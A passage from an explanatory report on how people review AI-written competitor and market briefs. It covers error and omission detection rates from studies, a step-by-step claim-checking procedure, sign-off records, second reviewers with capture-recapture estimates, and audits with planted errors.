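Williams also argues that reviewers can't catch some errors by checking only the output. A reviewer can compare a misquoted source with the record, but nothing in a draft shows that it leaves out a precedent. According to Williams, a reviewer can find such an omission only by redoing the work the tool was supposed to do, so reviewing the output can't, "even in principle", meet a duty to catch omissions.

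Williams is right that reviewers can't tell from the text alone what is missing, but they can also use their own knowledge, which takes much less work than starting again. For example, a doctor who reads a reply about a new medicine knows which warning should be there. The physicians in the planted-error study caught omissions about as often as other errors, and those in the *CARE* study found half of the omissions. Besides the output, the first group had the patient's message and their medical training, and the second had the source document.

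The work a reviewer needs to do depends on where the missing fact is. The condition missing from the Northfield brief is in a source that the brief cites, so a reviewer can find it by reading the whole source. If Northfield had also cut the price of a second product, in an announcement that the AI never found, the reviewer would have to already know about that cut or search for it.

Williams also points out that a reviewer can look for omissions in a market brief but can never establish that they have found them all, because the sources on a market have no fixed boundary. By contrast, when lawyers use software to sort documents, they can estimate what share of the relevant ones it found, because the collection is finite. Similarly, a patient reader can go through an annual report and list what a summary of it leaves out.

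Redoing the work isn't a perfect remedy either, because people leave things out too. Song and colleagues found omissions in six of their 50 AI drafts, but 21 of the 36 notes that physicians had written by hand for those six cases left out the same item. They conclude that the missing items probably weren't very important, but a person who wouldn't think to include a fact may also not notice when an AI leaves it out. Fox and colleagues had an AI compare 98 clinicians' notes with transcripts of the consultations, and it found at least one material discrepancy in every note. The standard was strict, and a short note can reasonably leave things out, but these results show that an independent human summary can't be assumed to be complete and accurate.

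In the research on AI notes that O'Kane and colleagues reviewed, omissions accounted for most errors, but only about 17% of them were serious enough to change a patient's diagnosis or treatment, compared with 44% of invented sentences. Nobody has worked out a similar split for business summaries, where an omitted product recall would matter to a board but an omitted change of office address would not.

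### If 30 briefs in 100 contain an error

Suppose a company produces 100 briefs, and 30 of them contain one error each. If reviewers catch and correct a third of the errors, 20 briefs go out signed but still containing an error. If they catch half, 15 do. To reduce that number to five, reviewers would have to catch 25 of the 30 errors, or 83%.

More faulty briefs get through review if each contains several errors. Suppose each of the 30 faulty briefs has three errors, and a reviewer has an independent one-in-three chance of finding each. The chance of finding all three is 1/27, so only about one of the 30 briefs would be fully corrected, and about 29 would still have at least one error. Reviewers who find one mistake often look harder for the next, which would reduce the number of errors missed.

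The record of corrections will also make the AI look better than it is. In the first example, a manager who sees that reviewers corrected ten briefs in 100 may conclude that the tool gets 90% right, when it actually gets 70% right. Williams similarly warns that the share of outputs reviewers accept unchanged can be high because the tool is reliable or because the reviewer is lenient.

A low detection rate also affects how long a check should last. In Lijo's formula, a reviewer who finds only a third of defects in 12 minutes has a κ of about 30 minutes instead of five. If 10% of drafts are defective and an escaped defect still wastes ten hours, the best check lasts about 20 minutes instead of 12. It finds only half the defects, so 5% of drafts go out with one, about six times as many as in the original example.

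### What is unknown about competitor and market summaries

None of these studies planted errors in a competitor or market brief and counted how many a reviewer found. The BCG experiment used business material but measured participants' answers, not how well they reviewed a text. The clinical studies measured review of medical text.

The share of errors that reviewers catch in competitor briefs could be higher or lower than the clinical figures. A strategy team can usually spend longer on a brief than a doctor spends on a message, and a price or revenue figure is easy to compare with its source. But a doctor can check a message against the patient's record, whereas much of the information about a rival comes from the rival's own marketing. Doctors also tend to know more about their patients than analysts know about a private competitor's contracts.

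Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, but nobody has a complete list of the natural errors to test reviewers against. Fox and colleagues cite a study of AI-generated notes in five countries, in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of the notes and an automated reviewer reported errors in 24.4% of the same notes. These percentages alone don't show whether the clinicians missed many errors or the software raised many false alarms. In another study they cite, ten clinicians agreed only weakly about whether an automated reviewer's flags pointed to real errors. Business reviewers might disagree even more, because they have no shared professional standard for what a brief must include.

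Researchers also know little about which errors reviewers miss. A reviewer who finds a third of all errors, including every one that would change the decision, does a better job than one who finds two thirds but misses an incorrect price. Fox and colleagues found no published figure for how often people notice that a fact is missing from its proper place when it appears elsewhere in the text. Their automated methods nearly always missed this kind of omission.

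Until a company has measured its own reviewers, it is prudent to assume that an ordinary careful read catches a third to a half of the errors in a brief. The clinical results make this a reasonable starting point, but a company's own results could easily fall outside that range.

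## Carrying out, recording and auditing the review

People reading a brief carefully tend to look up a source only when a sentence seems odd. That probably explains much of the low detection rate, because most of the errors described so far appear in sentences that read well. A reviewer can instead open the source for every claim, however plausible, and then search the sources for what the brief leaves out. Rasheed and Banerjee (2026) argue in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that the main effort in checking a research agent's report is this tracing rather than the reading.

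A full review has eight steps:

1. Fix the version, and write down what it is for.
2. List every claim that needs a source, one to a row.
3. Open the source cited for each claim and find the passage.
4. Judge whether the passage supports the whole claim.
5. If the source is weak or second-hand, follow its references back to whoever first produced the information.
6. List the material facts and conditions in the sources, and look for each one in the brief.
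7. Compare the strength of the brief's wording with the source's.
8. Approve the version, correct it or send it back.

No study has tested all eight steps together. The evidence for single steps comes mostly from studies of research papers, medical notes and quiz questions, so nobody knows how many more errors a strategy team would find by following the whole sequence.

### Checking what the brief claims

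The review record starts with the version because AI text is easy to change. If someone regenerates one paragraph after the review, the approval no longer covers the whole text. *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (2026) proposes shared records of who has checked what in research papers, with each evaluation tied to an exact version and a specific claim. A company can do the same with a read-only file and a version number. After any change, the reviewer rechecks the changed claims and any conclusions that depend on them.

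A model can draw up the list of claims, but a person should compare the list with the brief. People who tried *RefVerifier* (2026), a tool for checking references in scientific manuscripts, found that the claims it extracted sometimes included unrelated sentences. *FactReview* (2026), a system that helps peer reviewers, stores each claim with its page and passage, the evidence, a status and advice on how to use the result. A spreadsheet with those columns is enough for a market brief, with a separate row for each fact when a sentence contains two.

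Suppose one row for the Northfield brief reads "Northfield's revenue grew 8% last year" and cites an article in a trade magazine. The reviewer opens the article, searches for "8%" and finds it.

A reviewer who finds the number in the cited source still needs to check its context. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of numbers in papers written by AI research agents, tested whether software could trace each number to its source. A check that looked only for the value accepted nearly every claim with a genuine source, but it also accepted 87–95% of the claims whose number came from the wrong source or from none that the annotators could find. Scoring how well the surrounding contexts matched raised precision from 77% to 92%, although the stricter check passed only 60% of the genuine claims. The same figure often appears in a document for an unrelated reason, so a person searching for "8%"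 can be misled as easily as the software.

The trade magazine gives the figure as Northfield's revenue in the UK. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, instructs its AI judge to preserve all conditions, scale, dates, denominators and qualifications, and to treat a source that supports only one component of a claim as partial support. This rule also suits human reviewers. Under it, the revenue claim is partly supported, because the company, year and number are right but the scope is wrong.

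*CompareDR* also separates the question of whether the cited source supports a claim from the question of whether the claim is true. Reviewers easily confuse the two, but a true claim can be badly cited. A source that cannot be opened counts as neither support nor contradiction. Five labels cover most cases in a business brief: supported, partly supported, contradicted, no support found, and source unavailable. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), which checked the AI answers above Google's search results, separates literal support from support that the reader has to infer. Reviewers should note when they inferred support, because a colleague might not draw the same inference.

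The trade magazine isn't the original source of the revenue figure, so the reviewer checks Northfield's annual report, which gives growth of 8% in the UK and 5% for the whole company. The writer can use either figure if its scope is stated, but the UK figure may be better if the board is deciding on UK prices.

Sometimes a reviewer cannot trace a claim to whoever produced it. EY's figure, for example, led back to a McKinsey report that never existed. Such a claim has no known source, however many websites repeat it, and the brief should omit it or mark it as unverified.

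Another row reads "Northfield will enter Poland next year" and cites a company filing. The cited paragraph says only that Northfield "may consider" entering Poland, and gives no date. The reviewer changes the verb and deletes "next year". Comparing the wording should be a separate step because a reader who has just found the right paragraph tends to feel the job is done. When doctors reviewed 159 links between AI summaries and medical notes for *Traceable Text* (2024), they marked 12 as wrong and another 18 as having "semantic issues", where the summary diverged slightly from the note. The model was GPT-4, and newer ones may do better.

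### Finding the missing price condition

A third row reads "Northfield has cut its price by 15%" and cites the first paragraph of Northfield's announcement, which supports the claim. The fourth paragraph, which the row does not cite, limits the cut to new customers.

Traceable citations make a claim quick to check, but they do so by narrowing what the reviewer sees. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people who worked from retrieved passages were faster than people with the full text but more likely to miss key information. The reviewer should therefore read the whole source for any claim the decision depends on, or at least the whole section of a long filing.

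The reviewer then puts the brief aside and lists the announcement's answers to the company's standing questions about prices, along with any other material conditions. Next, the reviewer checks the brief for each item on the list. Breaking the search into specific questions also helped the automatic omission checks described earlier. The brief doesn't say who qualifies for the price cut, so the reviewer adds "for new customers" to the sentence about the cut rather than in a footnote, which could get lost when someone copies the sentence into a slide.

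Finding announcements that the AI never retrieved still takes a separate search or a colleague who follows Northfield closely.

Finally, the reviewer decides whether to correct the brief or send it back. Correcting it directly makes sense when the errors are few and unrelated. When there are several, sending it back is safer because more errors probably remain. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) tested AI tools on the kind of document-based questions reporters ask. It found hallucinations in 12 of 40 answers, and they tended to cluster. Eight of the Northfield brief's 20 claims lack full support, so the reviewer should send it back and check the new version rather than assume the corrections are right.

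The doctors who validated the summaries for *Traceable Text* typically needed 10–25 minutes for a 150-word summary and a 300-word note. That time included checking the links and proposing corrections, but a brief with 20 separate sources could easily take longer than the illustrative 24 minutes given earlier for level 3.

### Passages, explanations and critiques

Software can shorten the work by linking each claim to its source. *Traceable Text* describes an interface in which pointing at a phrase in a summary highlights the matching words in the source. Its developers recruited 21 people, mostly from a council of patients and families, and asked them questions about summaries containing real GPT-4 errors. Participants answered 70% of the questions correctly with the links and 12.5% with the same two texts but no links. The links also cut the time taken from 2.9 minutes to 1.8.

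The gap in the study is probably larger than a company would see. The answer to each question depended on noticing a disagreement between the summary and the source, whereas a reviewer has no question pointing towards the error. The study was also small and used short sources. Still, participants reported similar confidence with and without the links. People who were wrong seven times out of eight felt about as sure as people who were mostly right, so a reviewer's feeling of having checked properly is weak evidence that they did.

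The same interface can highlight every part of the source that the summary covers. The unhighlighted parts could help reviewers find omissions, but the study didn't measure this.

An AI could also explain whether the source supports the claim. Irons and colleagues tested this by asking 162 people to judge facts that an AI had extracted from articles about endangered animals. Thirty percent of the facts were wrong. Each person had either the full article, the three most relevant paragraphs or an AI explanation.

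| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for a correct judgement | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Judgements that were right | 86% | 83% | 81% |
| Answers accepted, when 70% were right | 72% | 65% | 87% |
| Wrong answers caught | about 74% | about 81% | about 41% |

The bottom row follows from the two above it. If d is the share of wrong answers caught, the percentage of right judgements minus the percentage of accepted answers equals 30 × (2d − 1).

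People with explanations accepted nearly every answer, including more than half of the wrong ones. They still scored well on overall accuracy because most answers were right. People who used the paragraphs rejected more correct answers. The differences in overall accuracy were small enough to be due to chance, so a company that tracked only accuracy would have preferred the explanations for their speed.

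The test put explanations at a disadvantage in one way. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but they prompted that AI to justify the answer even when it was wrong. A model told to look for faults might have misled people less. When the answers were lists or summaries, people did better with the full article than with explanations, and a market brief consists mostly of lists and summaries.

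Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found much the same thing at Google DeepMind without that design flaw. They had people fact-check sentences from Google's Gemini models with help from an AI assistant that searched the web. They then looked at the sentences the assistant was least confident about. Search results with quoted evidence raised people's accuracy from 71% to 79% when the assistant's own verdict was right, and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong. When people also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict, their accuracy rose further if the verdict was right, but fell below that of people with no help if it was wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) similarly reports that showing people a model's two best candidate answers raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points when the model was right, with no significant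 gain when it was wrong.

The help also stopped being useful as people improved. In a later round, after the same pool of raters had gained more practice, quoted evidence made no significant difference, and seeing the assistant's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than working alone. A tool that helps new analysts may therefore hinder experienced ones.

These results suggest that a reviewer should read the quoted passage and record a verdict before seeing the LLM judge's. If the two verdicts differ, the reviewer should check both against the source. The 11 people who tested *RefVerifier* already favoured checking verdicts themselves. They said they were reluctant to accept a "Support" verdict without looking and keen to recheck a "Not Supported" one, although these were survey answers rather than observed behaviour.

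In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models at OpenAI to write critiques of summaries. The critiques helped people find flaws they would have missed, including ones that human writers had planted to mislead. This seems to conflict with the results on explanations, probably because a critique directs reviewers to a possible fault they can confirm in the source, while a justification gives them a reason to stop looking. Someone still has to dismiss the wrong critiques, as Litvak's 360 comments per paper show.

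The evidence is weak that reading the source before the AI's text keeps reviewers from being led by it. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues had 34 people correct AI answers to workplace questions, using a reference document. In some tasks, participants had to read the document first, write their own answer first or highlight the relevant text. These steps improved answer quality overall but didn't significantly offset the harm from hallucinations. Some participants wrote a correct answer and then added the AI's conflicting one to it.

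An analyst who isn't sure which of two conflicting figures is right may leave both in. Recording a verdict on every row makes this harder, because someone would notice if both were marked as supported.

### Why warnings do little

Many companies put a warning such as "AI can make mistakes" above every summary. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews the research on such measures and distinguishes scepticism, verification and reliance, which studies often conflate. Scepticism is recognising that an answer may need checking. Verification is checking the answer against another source, which a person can attempt without finding the error. Reliance is whether the answer affects the person's decision.

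A warning can make readers more sceptical of AI without reducing its influence on them. In a trial that Blanchard and colleagues describe, a warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how far medical students followed its diagnostic advice. In another experiment, discrediting AI as a source lowered people's general trust in it but didn't reduce the influence of particular false claims. A general warning also applies equally to all 20 claims in a brief, so it doesn't help the reader decide which source to open first.

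*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) shows that giving reviewers precise information about errors can fail to change how much they edit. In the study, 26 researchers at NASA edited AI-written text about scientific papers, once with ordinary citations and once with an interface that marked unsupported claims and listed what the text had left out. The new interface lowered trust in the AI from 4.2 to 3.7 on a seven-point scale, but the researchers changed the text about as much in both cases. They had roughly 20 minutes for each task, and more than half mentioned time pressure. One wrote that the short time had led to depending on the AI more. The researchers also found the new interface harder to use.

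So the participants knew more about the text's faults but left most of it unchanged. A review procedure has to give people time to act on their doubts and require them to record what they did.

Targeted warnings look more promising. In a study across three kinds of task, descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail helped people find its errors, although Blanchard and colleagues consider the evidence limited. For competitor briefs, the equivalent would be a short note based on past corrections, with reminders such as "check whether growth figures cover the whole company" and "check who qualifies for a price change". Such a note is no harder to display than a general warning.

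### Citations that nobody opens

Citations could make matters worse if they reassure readers who never follow them. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions with answers from an invented AI called Theta. Half the answers were wrong. Each answer came with links to sources, a paragraph of explanation, both or neither. The table gives the share of people who ended up with the right answer.

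| Theta's answer came with | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67% | 22% |
| Explanation only | 78% | 17% |
| Sources only | 73% | 32% |
| Both | 80% | 23% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources helped in both cases. When Theta was wrong, adding an explanation to the sources removed most of their benefit, possibly because people felt less need to look further.

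Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened at least one link reached the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open any and about 20% for those who had none. The people who clicked may simply have been more careful, so opening links may not explain the whole difference. Even 37% is low, and a reviewer can open a page without finding the sentence that settles the question, so the review record should include that passage as well as a tick.

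When the AI gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding sources also raised people's confidence in their final answer from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7, although about two thirds of them were still wrong. Sources did more good than harm overall in this experiment, but Kim and colleagues used links that were all genuine and mostly accurate. The added confidence would be less justified with the unsupported citations common in AI research reports.

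Opening the citations seems to correct for this. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people who checked a chatbot's citations trusted its answers less. When people checked random citations, they trusted the answers no more than answers without citations. That comparison is based on only 193 checked answers.

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), a study involving staff at Meta, tested labels that show a chatbot's sources or its confidence. The researchers showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of one answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine, so nobody could open a source. Participants could barely tell correct answers from incorrect ones, rating their accuracy 3.78 and 3.63 out of 5 respectively. The labels had small effects on trust, and these effects disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right.

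Among people who saw a confidence label, a "high" label rather than a "low" one raised the accuracy rating by 0.15 points, about as much as the answer being correct did. In interviews for the same project, one person took high confidence to mean that the AI had already checked its answer. A company that buys a tool with such labels should probably hide them from reviewers, unless the vendor can show that answers labelled as confident are right more often in the company's kind of work.

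Readers can spot one warning sign, a contradiction, without leaving the page. Three of the 12 explanations that Kim and colleagues used for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that Brazil has over two thirds of South America's population, then gave figures that make it about half. People reached the right answer 30% of the time with these explanations and 17% with consistent ones, but the contradictions were unplanned, so the comparison covers only a few questions. Reading the whole brief once for figures that disagree is still worth the few minutes it takes, and would have exposed the two meanings of EY's $200 billion.

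### The sign-off record

A record that contains only "Approved", a name and a date doesn't show whether the reviewer opened any sources. It also doesn't show whether every claim passed or the brief just seemed right overall, which is how people often judge summaries. A useful record has seven entries. The example is for the Northfield board paper after one round of corrections.

| Entry | Northfield board paper |
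|---|---|
| Reviewer | Name and role; did not prepare the brief |
| Version | Version 2, saved as a read-only file |
| Intended use | Board decision on UK prices; not for customers or publication |
| Claims checked | 19 of 19 against the cited passage: 18 supported, one unverified |
| Saved sources | A dated copy of each source, with the supporting passage marked |
| Changes | Price cut limited to new customers; revenue growth limited to the UK; "will enter Poland" changed to "may consider entering"; four claims given new sources; one claim deleted |
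| Unresolved doubts | Northfield's renewal rate is a former employee's estimate, and the brief marks it as unverified |

If the sales team later wants to reuse the price comparison, the entry for intended use shows that nobody has approved it for customers.

The last entry lets reviewers record a doubt they have no time to resolve, instead of giving a plain yes or no. The directors can then judge whether the doubt about the renewal rate affects their decision. Without this option, a reviewer will either block the brief or keep quiet, and most people under a deadline will keep quiet.

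The record should also list software checks separately from human checks. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of AI systems that answer questions from documents, is a good model. Its ledger ties each number in the paper to a file and a location. The paper reports that software has rechecked every row and that the numbers match the stored results, but that independent human sign-off is still pending.

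Reviewers may fill in records like this without checking the sources. Asking them to mark the supporting passage helps, because that is hard to do without opening the source. A manager can also pick three rows at random and try to trace them back to their sources. If that takes more than a few minutes, the record isn't good enough for someone who has to explain an error later, as the chief constable of West Midlands Police had to.

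The review record stays open after the company releases a brief. *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* proposes linking each evaluation to later corrections and retractions. The equivalent for a company is to add to the record any error found later, who found it and who had received the brief by then. These errors are the most direct evidence of what the company's reviews miss.

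### When to use a second reviewer

Two reviewers who each find half the errors would together find 75% of them, if they miss errors independently. If each finds a third, together they would find about 56%. Jain and colleagues found a smaller gain from combining judgements, with individual raters right about 75% of the time and the majority vote of several raters right 81% of the time.

The company should pool everything that either reviewer finds and settle disagreements by checking the source. It should not decide sign-off by majority vote, because a summary that omits the condition on Northfield's price is still incomplete if only one reviewer notices.

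Adding a second reviewer also takes as much staff time as doubling the first reviewer's time. Under the formula for checking time given earlier, two reviewers spending 12 minutes each find no more than one spending 24. A second reviewer is therefore worth adding mainly when the two would notice different things, such as an accountant and a salesperson who has competed against Northfield. That is most likely to matter for publications and irreversible decisions. For other strategic briefs, a second person may only need to check the three or four claims on which the decision rests.

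The two reviewers have to work separately until both have finished. A reviewer who sees a colleague's list of errors will tend to confirm the items on it and may assume the rest of the brief is sound. The human checkers for *Measuring Google AI Overviews* labelled each claim independently before settling their differences. The company should keep both original lists as well as the agreed one, because it can use the overlap between the originals to estimate how many errors both reviewers missed.

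Suppose one reviewer, Ana, finds six errors and another, Ben, finds five, with three in common. Ben found three of Ana's six, which suggests that he finds about half of all errors. If his five errors are half of the total, there are about ten. In general:

Estimated total = (errors Ana found × errors Ben found) ÷ errors both found

If one reviewer finds six errors and another finds five, with three found by both, the estimated total is 6 × 5 ÷ 3 = 10. Together they found eight different errors, so about two remain. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch.

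The estimate depends heavily on the overlap:

| Errors in common | Different errors found | Estimated total | Estimated number left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| 4 | 7 | 7.5 | 0.5 |

The estimate for a single brief is very rough, because one more or one fewer shared error changes the conclusion from "nearly finished" to "start again". Adding up the counts from many briefs gives a steadier figure.

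The estimate also tends to be too low, because reviewers share blind spots. Suppose the brief also lacks five facts that neither Ana nor Ben could have known about. Their lists wouldn't change, and the formula would still give ten errors when there are 15. Obvious errors also bias the estimate downward, because both reviewers find them, which increases the overlap and makes each reviewer look better at finding errors in general than they are.

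The estimate is unreliable if the reviewers collaborate. If Ben reads Ana's list, confirms all six errors and adds one of his own, the formula gives 6 × 7 ÷ 6 = 7. All seven are already known, so the brief appears to have no errors left to find. If Ana checks only figures and Ben looks only for omissions, they will find almost none of the same errors, and the estimate will be far too high. The method needs two people who do the same full review independently, and only confirmed errors should count, since false alarms inflate the total.

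### Audits with planted errors

The other way to measure a review is to put known errors into briefs and count how many the reviewers find. Ben Green's argument implies that this kind of test is needed.

It is better to plant one error in each of ten briefs than ten in one brief, where they would be easy to notice. The errors should resemble those that AI tools make in the company's own work, such as a figure from the wrong year, a dropped "may" or a real source cited for the wrong claim. Several should be omissions, which are easy to create by deleting a condition. Reviewers should know that the company runs these tests but not when.

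Suppose reviewers find six of ten planted errors. The estimated detection rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 88%, so they could be missing anywhere from one in eight errors to nearly three quarters of them. If they found 30 of 50, the interval would be about 45% to 74%, and for 60 of 100 it would be about 50% to 70%. A small team may need a year or more to plant 50 errors. Until then, it can use the result to rule out extremes, but not to compare two analysts or to show that a new procedure is slightly better.

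The kinds of error found can be more informative than the total. A score of six out of ten might mean finding five of the six commission errors but only one of the four omissions. Such small numbers prove little, but they would be a good reason to look at how reviewers carry out step 6. Before blaming reviewers for an error that everyone missed, the company should change the procedure or the time allowed for it.

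Planted errors can also help estimate how many natural errors reviewers missed. If reviewers find 60% of the planted errors and nine natural errors in the same briefs, there were probably about 15 natural errors, of which six remain. Because the test was small, the interval around the 60% rate means that anything from about one to 25 could remain. The estimate assumes that planted and natural errors are equally hard to find, which may not be true. Reviewers may also be more alert than usual during a test, so the measured rate could be higher than their normal rate.

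A company can check its results by having an auditor who took no part in the review reopen every source in a random sample of signed briefs. The sample needs to be fairly large. If the auditor finds no errors in 20 briefs, as many as 14% of all signed briefs could still contain an error, at 95% confidence, and more if the auditor misses some errors.

A planted error may be left in the brief that goes to the board, and a board that acts on it has been misled by its own staff. It is safest to plant errors only in copies of old briefs that nobody will use again, though reviewers may recognise the briefs. For a live brief, someone other than the reviewer should keep the clean version and a list of every planted error. After the review, that person transfers the reviewer's genuine corrections to the clean version, instead of trying to remove the planted errors from the reviewed copy. They then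 compare the two files line by line, confirm that the clean version contains nothing on the list, and return it to the reviewer, whose sign-off applies only to that file. The brief can't go out until this is done, even if the board is about to meet.
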